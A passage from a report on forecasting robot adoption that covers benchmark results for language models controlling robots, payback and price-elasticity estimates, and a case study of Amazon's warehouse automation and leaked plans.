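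In April, the company introduced a model that often needs no such training. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can use an espresso machine, fold laundry and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. It also folded T-shirts on a type of robot that had never done laundry in training, and did so as well as expert human operators controlling that robot remotely for the first time. When a person coached it step by step, it could load a sweet potato into an air fryer, an unfamiliar appliance. Coaching adds to the cost of teaching the robot, but almost any employee could do it.

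Results on entirely new tasks are weaker. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes a model that can take its instructions from videos of people. After training on 43 simulated tasks, it succeeded 47% of the time on seven others, compared with 17% for a leading earlier model. *MotorMind* (2026) notes that robot models still commonly need new demonstrations and further training for a new setting or a different robot.

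General language models offer another route, since they can write their own robot-control code. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested several on a simulated Unitree G1, the mid-sized humanoid whose price appears above. Its *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice runs at a task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting, layouts and task details. Nobody engineered solutions for individual tasks, so the test comes close to measuring what a robot can do when *F*ⱼ is almost zero.

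The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model, including Astra, completed every episode of walking to a goal without disturbing packages. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. All the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

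The 61% figure gives playing a toy piano the same weight as doing a load of laundry, though only the laundry is work people are paid to do, so it doesn't measure task coverage. For a warehouse, the scores for walking, the conveyor task and putting a box on a shelf would be more relevant, weighted by the hours people spend on similar work.

### Simulated, staged and paid work

Simulated robots don't wear out, and simulated objects may not slip or bend like real ones. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review warns that simulations often miss the unpredictability of the physical world and favour situations their designers prepared for. However, in *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found little difference in results between matching simulated and real versions of 16 household tasks. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the OpenAI model, three attempts at each.

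| What the task requires | Example | Success in simulation | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping and aligning an object | Hanging up a hat | 67% | 80% |
| Controlling force without changing grip | Opening and closing a drawer | 48% | 48% |
| Controlling force while changing grip or contact | Unscrewing a bottle cap | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the 16 tasks had identical results in simulation and on the real robot, and the other six differed by one attempt. The researchers had carefully calibrated the simulation against real objects, so scores from other simulations may not carry over to real robots as well. For this model, the kind of contact a task required affected its results much more than whether the robot was real or simulated.

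In other tests, GPT-6 Astra was also better at deciding what to do than at doing it. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by the robot company Galbot, it followed navigation instructions 92% of the time but succeeded at only 48% of a set of manipulation tasks, even when it shared control with a trained robot model. *VICTR* (2026) also concludes that physical execution is the bottleneck. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot.

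These results are going out of date quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by the robotics company XDOF, in which real two-armed robots attempted 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model could spread out a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, finds the same acceleration across five benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. But in one test with real robots, the best language model still finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model fees, or $230 per hour of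 robot time. Todd estimated the early cost of AI at up to $10 an hour.

Playground projects that within a year the best model could finish nine in ten of these tasks for $12 each if the pace of the most recent three months continues, or about a quarter of them at the slower pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period on which to base a choice between these projections. Even $12 is much more than the $2.50 it would cost to have a person paid $30 an hour do a five-minute task.

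Tests based on actual jobs are even harder. 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical control in Robots' Last Exam, which uses workplace tasks such as making coffee and running a till.

Yet robots in paid work are often very reliable. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of warehouse picking robots at over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. DYNA Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed quality checks. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers, apparently faster than a person could, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. These robots succeed because their owners chose narrow tasks and controlled the setting. Figure AI showed a humanoid sorting parcels for an hour, with about 95% accuracy and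 four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain knew of no commercial use of it.

For a forecast about next year, the paid work robots already do is the best guide to *c*ⱼ, since a task they have done only in a laboratory will rarely reach many warehouses that soon. A forecaster looking five years ahead should also give some probability to tasks that robots can't yet do, because laboratory success rates have been doubling within months.

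### Redesigning the work around the robot

All these estimates concern whether a robot can do the tasks people do now, but businesses can also change the tasks. A washing machine cleans clothes without scrubbing them on a board, and a mobile robot that brings shelves to a picker eliminates the picker's walking without picking anything.

Rivière and Denain think robots are good at picking items in warehouses partly because a company can design the building around them. They mention Staples Canada, which replaced conveyors with robots in a fulfilment centre that handles nearly half of its national online orders. Svanberg and colleagues left such changes out of their estimate, though they acknowledge that the changes could matter much more over the longer term, as happened when factories adopted electricity.

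Redesign could more than double the savings in the picking example without any improvement in the robots. Suppose the warehouse persuades its suppliers to put half of the awkward items in rigid boxes. The robots then handle 63,000 items a day, which takes 23 hours of attendance. People pick the other 9,000, which takes 38 paid hours with the same allowance for waiting as before. The warehouse saves 62 of its original 123 hours, or 51%, up from 23%.

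Some of that saving may only shift work to the suppliers, if their employees put the items in boxes by hand. The boxes also cost money and take up space, so the expense belongs in *F*ⱼ, like any other engineering for the task. A warehouse can spread that expense over millions of items. Coverage of today's tasks is a better guide for homes and building sites, because a family can't reorganise its home every time it buys a new pan and building sites change every day.

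For warehouses and factories, it is safer to estimate coverage twice, once for the work as people do it now and once for the best layout that somebody has already built. The first figure is how much a robot could take over in an existing building. The second is more useful for new buildings and for forecasts long enough that companies will have replaced the old ones.

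## Estimating how buyers respond to lower costs

An employer may decide not to buy a robot even if it costs less per hour than a worker and can do enough of the work. The employer has to pay for the robot before it saves any money, and the savings depend on orders that may not last. The employer may also wait because the same robot might be cheaper next year.

### Payback and required return

The payback period is the time an investment takes to return its cost in savings:

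payback period = installed cost ÷ (yearly value of the work done − yearly running cost).

The picking station from the earlier example costs $93,000. At a wage of $30 an hour, it does $75,600 worth of work a year, and its upkeep and attendance cost $33,300. It therefore saves $42,300 a year and pays for itself in 2.2 years. With one shift instead of two, it saves $16,500 a year and takes 5.6 years to pay for itself.

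If the warehouse's owner approves only projects that pay back within two years, a machine that lasts eight years must earn a return of about 48% a year. The owner would therefore turn down the two-shift station, which earns 43%. A five-year limit would require a return of about 12%.

The station's hourly cost of $19.60 assumed that the owner would accept an 8% return. At a required return of 48%, the same station costs $31.70 an hour, slightly more than the worker. So a forecaster who compares hourly costs with wages also needs to know what return buyers require. If only the arm got cheaper, its price would have to fall by 27%, to $22,600, before the station met the two-year limit.

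### Why a falling price can delay a purchase

A warehouse with five years left on its lease could buy a $60,000 robot that would save $20,000 a year until the lease ends and then be worthless. If the price is steady, the warehouse should buy now. Waiting a year would lose $20,000 of savings and gain only the interest on $60,000, which is $4,800 at 8%.

Now suppose the manager expects the price to fall by 30% within a year, to $42,000. Waiting would gain the warehouse $18,000 from the lower price plus the $4,800 of interest, which is more than the lost savings, so it waits. A year later, waiting for another 30% fall would gain it only $12,600 plus $3,360 of interest, which is less than the lost savings, so it buys.

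In this example it pays to wait a year when

*rP*₀ + (*P*₀ − *P*₁) > *S*,

where *r* is the interest rate, *P*₀ is today's price, *P*₁ is next year's price and *S* is a year's savings. Put another way, a robot is worth buying now only if its payback period is shorter than 1 ÷ (*r* + the expected yearly fall in price). Unitree's average humanoid price fell by 36% from 2024 to 2025. A buyer who expected that to continue should wait unless the robot would pay for itself within 2.3 years. For an industrial arm whose price falls by less than 3% a year, the limit is more than nine years, so there is little reason to wait.

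A confident forecast of cheap humanoids can therefore hold back their sales. If prices follow an experience curve, lower sales would also slow the fall in price. Expecting a better robot next year has the same effect as expecting a cheaper one.

Uncertain demand can justify waiting even when the price is steady. Suppose the $60,000 robot saves $20,000 in its first year, then either $32,000 or $8,000 a year, with equal odds, depending on whether the warehouse keeps its largest client. The average is still $20,000 a year, and buying now is worth about $19,900 after costs and interest. The warehouse could instead wait a year and buy only if the client stays. That plan is worth about $21,300 on average, because it avoids buying a robot that would save only $8,000 a year.

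### How much more companies buy when prices fall

Price elasticity is the percentage change in the number of robots bought for a one percent change in their price. If the elasticity *E* is constant, a change in price from *P*₀ to *P*₁ multiplies that number by (*P*₁ ÷ *P*₀)ᴱ.

Estimating how buyers respond to lower costs is difficult because prices and sales affect each other, and a recession or a better robot can change both. In *Robots and Employment*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022) partly addressed this problem by comparing Japanese industries between 1978 and 2017. Industries use different kinds of robots, whose prices changed at different rates. In 1982, transport machinery makers spent 46% of their robot budget on welding robots, while electrical machinery makers spent 76% on assembly robots. Welding robot prices then fell faster than assembly robot prices, so robot costs fell more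 for transport machinery makers than for electrical machinery makers.

The researchers built a price index for each industry from these differences:

ln *p*ᵢₜ = Σ *s*ₐᵢ ln *p*ₐₜ,

where *p*ₐₜ is the average price of robots for application *a* in period *t*, and *s*ₐᵢ is that application's share of industry *i*'s robot spending at the start. They then tested whether industries whose index fell faster ended up with more robots. Their method removes permanent differences between industries and anything that affected all industries at once. It also controls for changes in the workforce, trade and other technology.

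The estimated price elasticity is −1.54, with a 95% range of roughly −1.0 to −2.1. At that elasticity, a 10% price cut would lead to about 18% more robots, and halving the price would nearly triple the number.

The figure refers to the number of robots in use. Yearly purchases can change much more sharply, because the world has about 8.5 times as many industrial robots as it installs in a year. If a 1% price cut made companies want 1.54% more robots, they would need about 78,000 extra, or 13% of a year's installations. Purchases would jump while companies added these robots, then settle about 1.5% above their old path. The study uses five-year averages, so it doesn't show how long this adjustment takes.

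The estimate has several weaknesses for forecasting:

- It combines the effect of lower prices with that of better robots. Adachi and colleagues expect technical progress to cut prices and widen the range of tasks at the same time, and they cannot separate the two. A manufacturer that merely accepts a lower profit should expect a smaller response.
- The price is a unit value, so a shift to smaller robots can lower it while raising the robot count, which makes buyers look more responsive than they are. The researchers' adjustment for quality left their conclusions broadly unchanged.
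- The price leaves out integration. The researchers assume that integration costs fell at a similar pace. If those costs didn't fall, buyers saw a much smaller reduction in installed cost than the index suggests, and their response to installed cost was stronger than −1.54.
- The data cover only 13 industry groups in one country. The researchers also repeated the analysis with export prices and with prices paid by other industries, but their main table gives those checks only for employment.

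Still, −1.54 is a reasonable starting point for industrial arms. At a 20% learning rate, the average price of an arm would fall from $31,000 to $27,200 by 2030. With this elasticity, the number of robots in use would then rise by 22%, or about 4% a year. The world stock grew by 9% in 2025, so price cuts of this size would explain less than half of growth at that rate.

This estimate is a poor guide to humanoids because it comes from machines that already worked in factories. If the average price of a humanoid fell from $24,000 to $5,000, the same formula would predict eleven times as many, but the starting number consists mostly of robots for shows and research.

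### Tax breaks as a test

A tax change can alter the cost of a robot without changing the robot. Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2024), in *Robots on Sale*, studied a Japanese tax break that ran from January 2014 to March 2017. For its first two years, larger companies could deduct the full cost of advanced equipment immediately instead of over many years. Larger companies had no such benefit before 2014, whereas smaller companies had some special deduction throughout.

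The researchers asked 13,000 manufacturers which robots they had bought since 2010, and 1,681 replied. Going from no special deduction to a full one raised a company's chance of buying a robot in a given year by about 2.5 percentage points, which is substantial given that the companies reported roughly 15 purchases per 100 company-years. They leased the robot in only 0.6% of cases, so nearly all carried the risk of falling demand themselves.

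This is cleaner evidence that cost matters, but it doesn't provide an elasticity. The paper describes its measure of robot spending as a logarithm in the text but as tens of millions of yen in the table, so the change in the chance of buying is safer to use than the spending estimate. Because the offer was temporary, some companies may also have bought robots earlier than they otherwise would have. The 12.9% response rate is also a concern, although companies that answered only after a reminder had bought about as many robots as the others. The survey probably misses some early purchases, because companies didn't have to list robots they had scrapped.

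In 2018, South Korea made robots more expensive for medium-sized and large companies by cutting its tax credit for automation. The credit fell from 5% to 3% of the purchase cost for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, while small companies kept their 7% credit. Braun and four colleagues report in a chapter of *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) that robot installations in Korean industries then fell by about 30% relative to the same industries in Japan, on average from 2018 to 2021.

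That is a remarkably large response to a price increase of about 2%, or about $440 on a typical $22,000 Korean robot. An elasticity of −1.54 would imply 3% fewer robots in use. Even if companies had adjusted fully within those four years, and Korea had the world's ratio of robots to installations, purchases would have been only about 10% lower on average.

Other changes probably explain much of the gap. The new government was raising other taxes on large companies, and Korean installations had started to fall in 2017, before the credit changed. Braun attributes that early fall to the announcement of the reform, but the end of an investment boom could equally explain it. Using Japan as the comparison also affects the gap, because Japanese installations vary widely from year to year.

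In the study's company accounts, the response to losing part of the credit appears to depend on access to finance, which an elasticity leaves out. Among companies the study classes as short of finance, those that lost part of the credit cut total investment by about 5% of their assets relative to similar companies that kept it. Companies with easier access to finance made no significant cut. A forecaster who assumes that every buyer can borrow at 8% will miss this difference.

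### Why price explains little about countries and years

Robot makers sell much the same machines in China and Japan, yet in 2025 installations rose by 20% in China and fell by 19% in Japan. A common world price cannot explain these opposite changes, but a small local difference could in principle. Japan's stock of robots equals roughly ten years of installations, so a 19% drop in purchases may mean that companies wanted only about 2% fewer robots. Slightly fewer orders for those companies' products could cause that as easily as a slightly higher robot price.

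The growth in China's robot sales in 2025 looks more like a wave of factory investment than a response to cheap local robots, because factories bought more foreign robots as well as more Chinese ones. According to the IFR, Chinese suppliers sold 15% more robots at home that year, while their share of the market slipped from 57% to 55%. This implies that foreign suppliers' sales there rose by about 27%.

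Business cycles and the plans of a few industries seem to explain most of the year-to-year change. Electrical and transport machinery makers accounted for 68% of robot spending in Japan in 2017, so a pause in those two industries is enough to cause a national slump. In South Korea, the IFR expects new investment by carmakers to take effect in 2027 and 2028.

Wages matter more over the long run, and the evidence for their effect is better within countries than between them. *Low-skilled immigration and automation*, a study of South Korean workplaces, finds that companies adopt less automation when immigrant labour is easier to find. Between countries, other differences can outweigh wages. China has lower wages than Japan but far more factories, and it installed almost ten times as many robots. A forecast based on wages alone would rank the two countries in the wrong order.

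Subsidies can raise the level of purchases, as the Japanese tax break did. They would explain a 20% jump in one year only if they had grown or were about to end. The supply of integrators is harder to assess because the IFR doesn't record who installs the machines. A shortage of integrators would keep installations low even if robots became much cheaper.

Japan also shows that other forces can outweigh price for decades. Robots per worker rose quickly there in the 1980s, then levelled off or fell from the 1990s, even as welding robots kept getting cheaper. Adachi and colleagues attribute this to a shrinking manufacturing sector and low returns on investment in general. They think Japan adopted robots so early partly because long-term employment and company-wide unions gave workers less reason to object.

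### Who buys robots

The broadest evidence on American buyers comes from the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) analyses the survey's technology questions, which went to more than 300,000 companies and covered 2016 to 2018. Only 2.0% of companies used robots, but they employed 15.7% of workers. In manufacturing, 8.7% of companies used robots, and they employed 45.1% of workers.

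These worker shares count everyone at a company that has a robot anywhere, including people in its offices and other plants. Data on individual plants give a narrower measure. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) reports that more than 30% of workers in industries such as transport equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber worked at plants with robots. Neither measure shows how many people work beside a robot or could lose work to one.

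Germany has more robots per manufacturing worker than the United States, but its robots are just as concentrated in a small share of plants. Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier (2024), in *Robot Adoption at German Plants*, find that 1.55% of all plants and 8.22% of manufacturing plants used robots in 2018. The top 5% of robot-using plants owned more than half of the robots. Deng and colleagues also find that large plants, exporters and plants short of labour were more likely to go on to adopt robots.

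Large plants are more likely to use robots because they can spread the cost of integration over more hours of work. In the American survey, 5.1% of companies in the top 1% of their industry by employment used robots, compared with 1.7% of those just above the median. Younger companies were also more likely to use them than older ones of the same size, perhaps because they had fewer existing jobs and routines to reorganise.

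The survey also asked what had held companies back. They could choose more than one answer.

| Factor limiting the use of robots | Companies without robots | Companies with robots |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to this business | 50% | 8% |
| Too expensive | 7% | 17% |
| Lack of capital | 1% | 7% |
| Technology not mature | 1% | 4% |
| Lack of skilled people | 1% | 4% |
| Nothing | 41% | 64% |

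If every company that called robots too expensive had bought one, the share of companies using them would have risen from 2% to about 9%. Companies that already had robots were more likely to complain about price than those without, so a price cut might mainly lead existing users to buy more.

Like the Canadian companies that called robotics irrelevant, these companies were judging the robots available at the time. And a baker who doesn't know what robots cost or can do may well tick "not applicable".

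### The diffusion curve

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. Forecasters usually describe this with a logistic curve:

*A*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*b*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *A* is the share of companies using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *b* sets the speed, and *t*₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling.

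We can learn very little about the ceiling from early data. Suppose adoption rises from 1% to 2% of companies in four years. The table gives three curves that fit both points exactly, with ceilings of 10%, 30% and 90%.

| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 1.20% | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 2 | 1.43% | 1.42% | 1.42% |
| 3 | 1.70% | 1.69% | 1.68% |
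| 4 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 10 | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 8.7% | 17.0% | 24.8% |
| 30 | 9.8% | 26.7% | 62.0% |

During the first four years, the curves differ by at most about 0.01 percentage points. A random survey of 10,000 companies would have a standard error about nine times that size, and even 300,000 companies would not be enough to tell the curves apart. But after 30 years, the highest forecast is more than six times the lowest.

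The ceiling therefore has to come from a separate source, such as an estimate of how many companies have enough suitable work to meet their required payback period. The ceiling can also change. Cheaper integration would add smaller plants to the potential buyers, and a robot that could handle loose bags and cables would add warehouses that had no use for earlier models. A curve fitted before such a change would level off too soon.

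Industrial robots have taken decades to spread. Japan's robot association has records of shipments from 1974, and the country's robot stock grew rapidly in the 1980s. According to Adachi and colleagues, rapid growth followed in Germany, South Korea and the United States in the 1990s and 2000s, and in China in the 2010s, one to three decades after Japan. In 2018, more than 40 years after the Japanese records begin, about 91% of American manufacturing companies still had no robots, but the companies that had them employed nearly half of manufacturing workers. A forecast of how long adoption will take has to specify whether it measures the share of companies that have robots or the share of workers those companies employ.

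## Testing the estimates against Amazon's warehouses

Amazon bought a robot maker in 2012 and now runs more than a million robots, so its warehouses are a good place to check estimates of cost, coverage and adoption. But Amazon publishes few yearly figures, and the most detailed projections of what its robots will save come from leaked documents that the company disputes.

### From carrying shelves to picking items

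Amazon paid $775 million for the robot maker, Kiva Systems, according to Fortune (2025). Kiva's wheeled robots carried towers of shelves to employees who had previously walked miles around the warehouse to collect products. The robots didn't have to recognise or grip products, which helps explain why Amazon automated carrying so early.

Amazon also automated some of its packing, and by October 2024 it had converted more than 120 packing machines in the United States from making plastic bags to making paper ones. It introduced robot arms years after it bought Kiva. Robin and Cardinal handle sealed packages, while Sparrow picks up individual products, which vary much more. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) describes another arm, Vulcan, which uses a camera and a suction cup to take products out of the storage towers. The order in which Amazon automated these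 tasks roughly follows a coverage cost curve, with uniform loads first and awkward items last.

Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow each took at least three years to go from concept to production, according to Amazon's announcement *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Wide use took longer. Four years after unveiling Cardinal and Sparrow in 2022, Amazon was still planning to more than double its fleet of such arms.

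| System | Work | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kiva robots and their successors | Carrying shelves and goods | Bought in 2012; more than 200,000 mobile robots by the end of 2019 |
| Robin, Cardinal and Sparrow | Moving packages and picking products | Three or more years from concept to production; fleet still expanding fast in 2026 |
| Blue Jay | Picking, stowing and consolidating products | Just over a year from concept to production; out of use four months after its announcement |
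| Project Tetromino | Sorting and staging parcels at delivery stations | Pilot in 2028, according to a leaked plan that Amazon disputes |

People still do much of the work at Amazon's warehouses. Stroh (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Amazon’s automated Washington warehouse*, describes a building in Kent that can handle more than a million items a day, with mobile robots, automated packing machines and employees at workstations. In a 2026 letter to shareholders, Amazon said it was still in the "early stages" of using robotics, 14 years after it bought Kiva.

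### Robots beside workers and orders

Amazon has released robot counts and headcounts at different times and for different places, so only a few can be compared.

| Date | Robots | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | under 400,000 in the US |
| End of 2019 | more than 200,000 | |
| July 2025 | about 1 million | almost 1.6 million worldwide |
| October 2025 | about 1 million | almost 1.2 million in the US |
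| October 2026 | about 1 million | |

The pair of figures for July 2025 comes from heise's *Amazon.com apparently hopes to replace 600.000 US employees with robots*. The 2018 figure follows from a report that Amazon's US workforce more than tripled between 2018 and October 2025.

Amazon's robot fleet grew about 34% a year between the end of 2019 and July 2025. At that rate, it would have passed 1.4 million robots by October 2026. But PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts a Million Robots Behind Its AI Ambitions* (2026) reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, still spoke of a million on that month's earnings call. Growth may have slowed, or Jassy may have been repeating a round number.

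Rising orders increased both robots and jobs for most of this period. In 2023, Amazon claimed to have added more than 800,000 US jobs in five years. The correlation between robots and jobs therefore doesn't show that robots create warehouse jobs.

Amazon tends to report growth rates for the number of items it handles instead of yearly totals. Amazon (2026) reports that units sold grew 15% in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest growth since the end of the Covid lockdowns. Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the next earnings call, gives 17% for the second quarter. The 17% figure overstates the trend because Amazon had moved its Prime Day sale into the second quarter in most of its largest markets, after holding it entirely in the third quarter the year before.

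### The leaked projections

In October 2025, The New York Times described internal documents about Amazon's automation plans. apicciano's *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs with Robots*, a blog post, reproduces the article. Amazon's automation team expected to avoid more than 160,000 US hires by 2027, which would save about 30 cents on each item that Amazon picks, packs and delivers. The plan would cost less than $10 billion and save $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. By 2033, Amazon would avoid more than 600,000 hires. It would sell twice as many products with a US workforce no larger than today's, which implies about half the labour per item. The robotics team's ultimate goal was to automate 75% of operations.

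Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected the view of one group, not its overall hiring strategy. According to heise, spokeswoman Kelly Nantel told The Verge that thousands of documents of varying accuracy circulate inside the company. Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's operations, argued that savings in one part of the business had long paid for new jobs elsewhere, such as at rural delivery depots.

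The reply is reasonable but incomplete. An automation team has an incentive to promise large savings, and "hires avoided" depends on the team's own estimate of how many people Amazon would otherwise need. But directors saw a version of the plan, so it was more than an isolated memo. We can also check whether its numbers are consistent with each other.

If the avoided hires build up evenly from zero at the start of 2025 to 160,000 at the end of 2027, they average 80,000 over the three years, or 240,000 person-years. The $12.6 billion in savings then comes to $52,500 per person-year, or about $26 an hour for full-time work. Bloomberg's *Amazon Aims to Hire 250,000 Holiday Season Workers, Same as 2024* (2025) puts average pay for permanent roles at $23 an hour, and benefits could account for the difference. The savings and the avoided hires are therefore consistent if nearly all the savings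 come from labour.

At less than $62,500 per avoided hire, the plan would also pay for itself in about 1.2 years once everything is running, well within the two-year limit used in the earlier payback example. The hypothetical picking station in that example costs about $108,000 for each full-time job it saves, after allowing for attendants. Either Amazon can automate for much less than that, or its team's estimate was optimistic.

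The projected saving of 30 cents per item equals the cost of about 41 seconds of work at $26 an hour. If a person takes ten seconds to pick an item, a robot that picked it at no cost would save only 7 cents. Most of the projected saving must therefore come from other work, such as stowing, packing, sorting and moving goods between these steps.

The saving would average $4.2 billion a year, or 14% of the $29.6 billion operating income that Amazon (2026) reported for its North American segment in 2025.

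### Shreveport and Stone Mountain

Amazon opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2024 as a template for later buildings. Fortune (2024) reported that automation was expected to speed up order processing by 25% and cut the cost of serving customers by 25%. According to the leaked documents, Shreveport used about a thousand robots and employed a quarter fewer workers in its first year than it would have without automation. Amazon expected the reduction to reach about half in 2026.

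If the site's 2,000 employees already reflect that first reduction, it would have needed about 2,670 without automation. The robots would have displaced about 670 jobs, or two jobs for every three robots. If the site instead needed half as many employees for the same volume of work, the robots would displace about 1,330 jobs in total.

Shreveport also had more than 160 robotics technicians, who earned at least $24.45 an hour, about a quarter more than the starting pay for ordinary staff. If the site runs around the clock and each technician works 40 hours a week, about 38 are on duty at any time, or one for every 26 robots. That is much lighter staffing than one attendant for every five picking stations. But many of the thousand robots are probably mobile ones, which don't have grip failures, and other employees may clear some of the faults.

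Amazon is retrofitting a five-year-old warehouse at Stone Mountain, near Atlanta. The warehouse had about 4,000 workers, and an internal analysis projected that it would process 10% more items with as many as 1,200 fewer people. At the old productivity, 10% more items would have required 4,400 people, so the projected displacement is up to 1,600 jobs. Labour per item would fall by up to 36%.

Amazon planned no layoffs there and expected the workforce to shrink as people left, so local job seekers would notice the change before current employees did. According to the documents, Amazon might also rely more on temporary staff after the retrofit, which makes headcount a poor measure of the remaining work. Amazon said the final number could change and that some buildings would have more employees after a retrofit.

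These two sites cast some doubt on the company-wide projection. Amazon planned to copy the Shreveport design in about 40 facilities by the end of 2027. If each copy displaced between 1,330 and 1,600 jobs, the total would be 53,000 to 64,000, at most 40% of the projected 160,000. The rest would have to come from other retrofits or smaller improvements across the network. The New York Times doesn't break the total down, so the gap remains unexplained, but it doesn't prove the projection wrong.

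### What has happened since the leak

The day after the New York Times article appeared, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a set of coordinated robot arms that did the work of three separate stations. Blue Jay was already operating in one South Carolina building and could handle about 75% of the types of item that Amazon stores (a share of item types, not of working time). Amazon attributed its quick development to AI and simulation, and expected it to become a core technology at its same-day delivery sites. According to a note added to Greenawalt's announcement in February 2026, Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, but the underlying technology would continue in other projects.

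Amazon gave no reason in that note. A forecaster who had counted Blue Jay as deployed in October 2025 would have been wrong within months. Its case shows that faster development doesn't guarantee faster adoption, because a prototype can reach a working warehouse in one year and still fail there. AI may mainly make it cheaper for a company that tries many designs to find out which ones to drop.

Amazon's older designs did better. In July 2026, Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said the company expected to more than double its fleet of robotic arms like Cardinal and Sparrow that year and was retrofitting existing buildings, according to Statementdog. This fits the leaked plan, but we can't convert it into hours of work without knowing how many arms Amazon started with. Olsavsky also said that the cost of serving customers was still falling. Amazon had also been shortening shipping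 distances, placing stock better and combining more items per delivery, so we can't attribute the whole drop to robots.

BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) describes an upgraded mobile robot with new software that lets it respond to conversational prompts. This could make the robots easier to direct, but it adds little to coverage because carrying goods was the first work Amazon automated.

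At a warehouse in Tracy, California, hundreds of robots do repetitive tasks while some workers move into technical roles. The title of IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026) is senior manager Mohammed Khan's answer when asked whether robots would eventually replace warehouse jobs, including Khan's own. The new technical roles are consistent with the leaked projections, which included more technicians but fewer workers overall.

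Amazon's seasonal hiring figures are less clear evidence against displacement than they appear, because the 2021 figure and the later ones count different kinds of job. Amazon announced plans to hire 250,000 people for the holidays in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers* (Hale, 2026) reports a record for 2026. In 2021, Amazon advertised 150,000 seasonal jobs, but it had separately announced 125,000 full-time and part-time jobs in warehouses and transport. The later figure of 250,000 combines all these kinds of job, so hiring may have fallen between 2021 and 2023.

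Automation could be displacing workers even if seasonal hiring does set a record. If this season's orders are 15% larger than last year's, Amazon would need about 288,000 seasonal hires to keep the same number per item, and a smaller record would mean fewer hires per item. A shift from permanent to temporary staff, like the one the documents describe for Stone Mountain, would also raise seasonal hiring without adding any work.

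The rapid growth in orders has been the bigger surprise since the leak. Doubling sales between 2024 and 2033 requires growth of about 8% a year. At 15% a year, sales would double in five years, so Amazon would have to automate much faster than planned to keep its workforce flat. Its headcount could therefore rise even if the robots do everything the team promised.

### Project Tetromino and the delay after design

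Amazon's delivery stations, the last stop before a parcel is delivered, remain mostly manual. Workers often sort parcels by hand, bag them and set them out for drivers, as Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations*. In August 2026, Business Insider described a leaked plan, Project Tetromino, to automate the stations.

The plan would put $103 million into a pilot station in 2028, then add five stations in 2029 and ten more in 2030. Total investment would pass $530 million by 2029, which implies about $85 million for each station after the pilot. Amazon called the details inaccurate and said Tetromino was an early-stage concept, one of many it evaluates.

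Under the disputed schedule, Amazon would have 16 automated stations at the end of 2030, four years after the plan became public. If it then added ten a year, it would have 66 by the end of 2035. Much of the technology already exists. Boxbot, a startup whose storage trays put parcels in order for loading, may supply part of the system, and its chief executive told GeekWire that the company had deployed live systems over the last several years. Amazon would still have to fit such equipment into its own operation, build a pilot, learn from it and convert sites one at a time. A forecaster who dated the change from a working demonstration would therefore predict it years too early.

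The case for automation also depends heavily on volume. Amazon has said that a new rural delivery station creates about 170 on-site jobs. Eliminating all of them, at $52,500 each, would save $8.9 million a year, so an $85 million station would take more than nine years to pay for itself. The leaked plan suggests that Tetromino could process packages 2.5 times as fast as current stations. If it also replaced 2.5 times as many workers, the payback period would fall to just under four years, but only if there were enough parcels to run it at full speed. Tetromino therefore makes more sense in large cities than in small towns.

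### Which cost measure fits the record

Robot purchase prices would have been a poor guide to how Amazon automated its warehouses. After Amazon acquired Kiva, it no longer bought its main robots from an outside supplier, so forecasters had no market price to follow.

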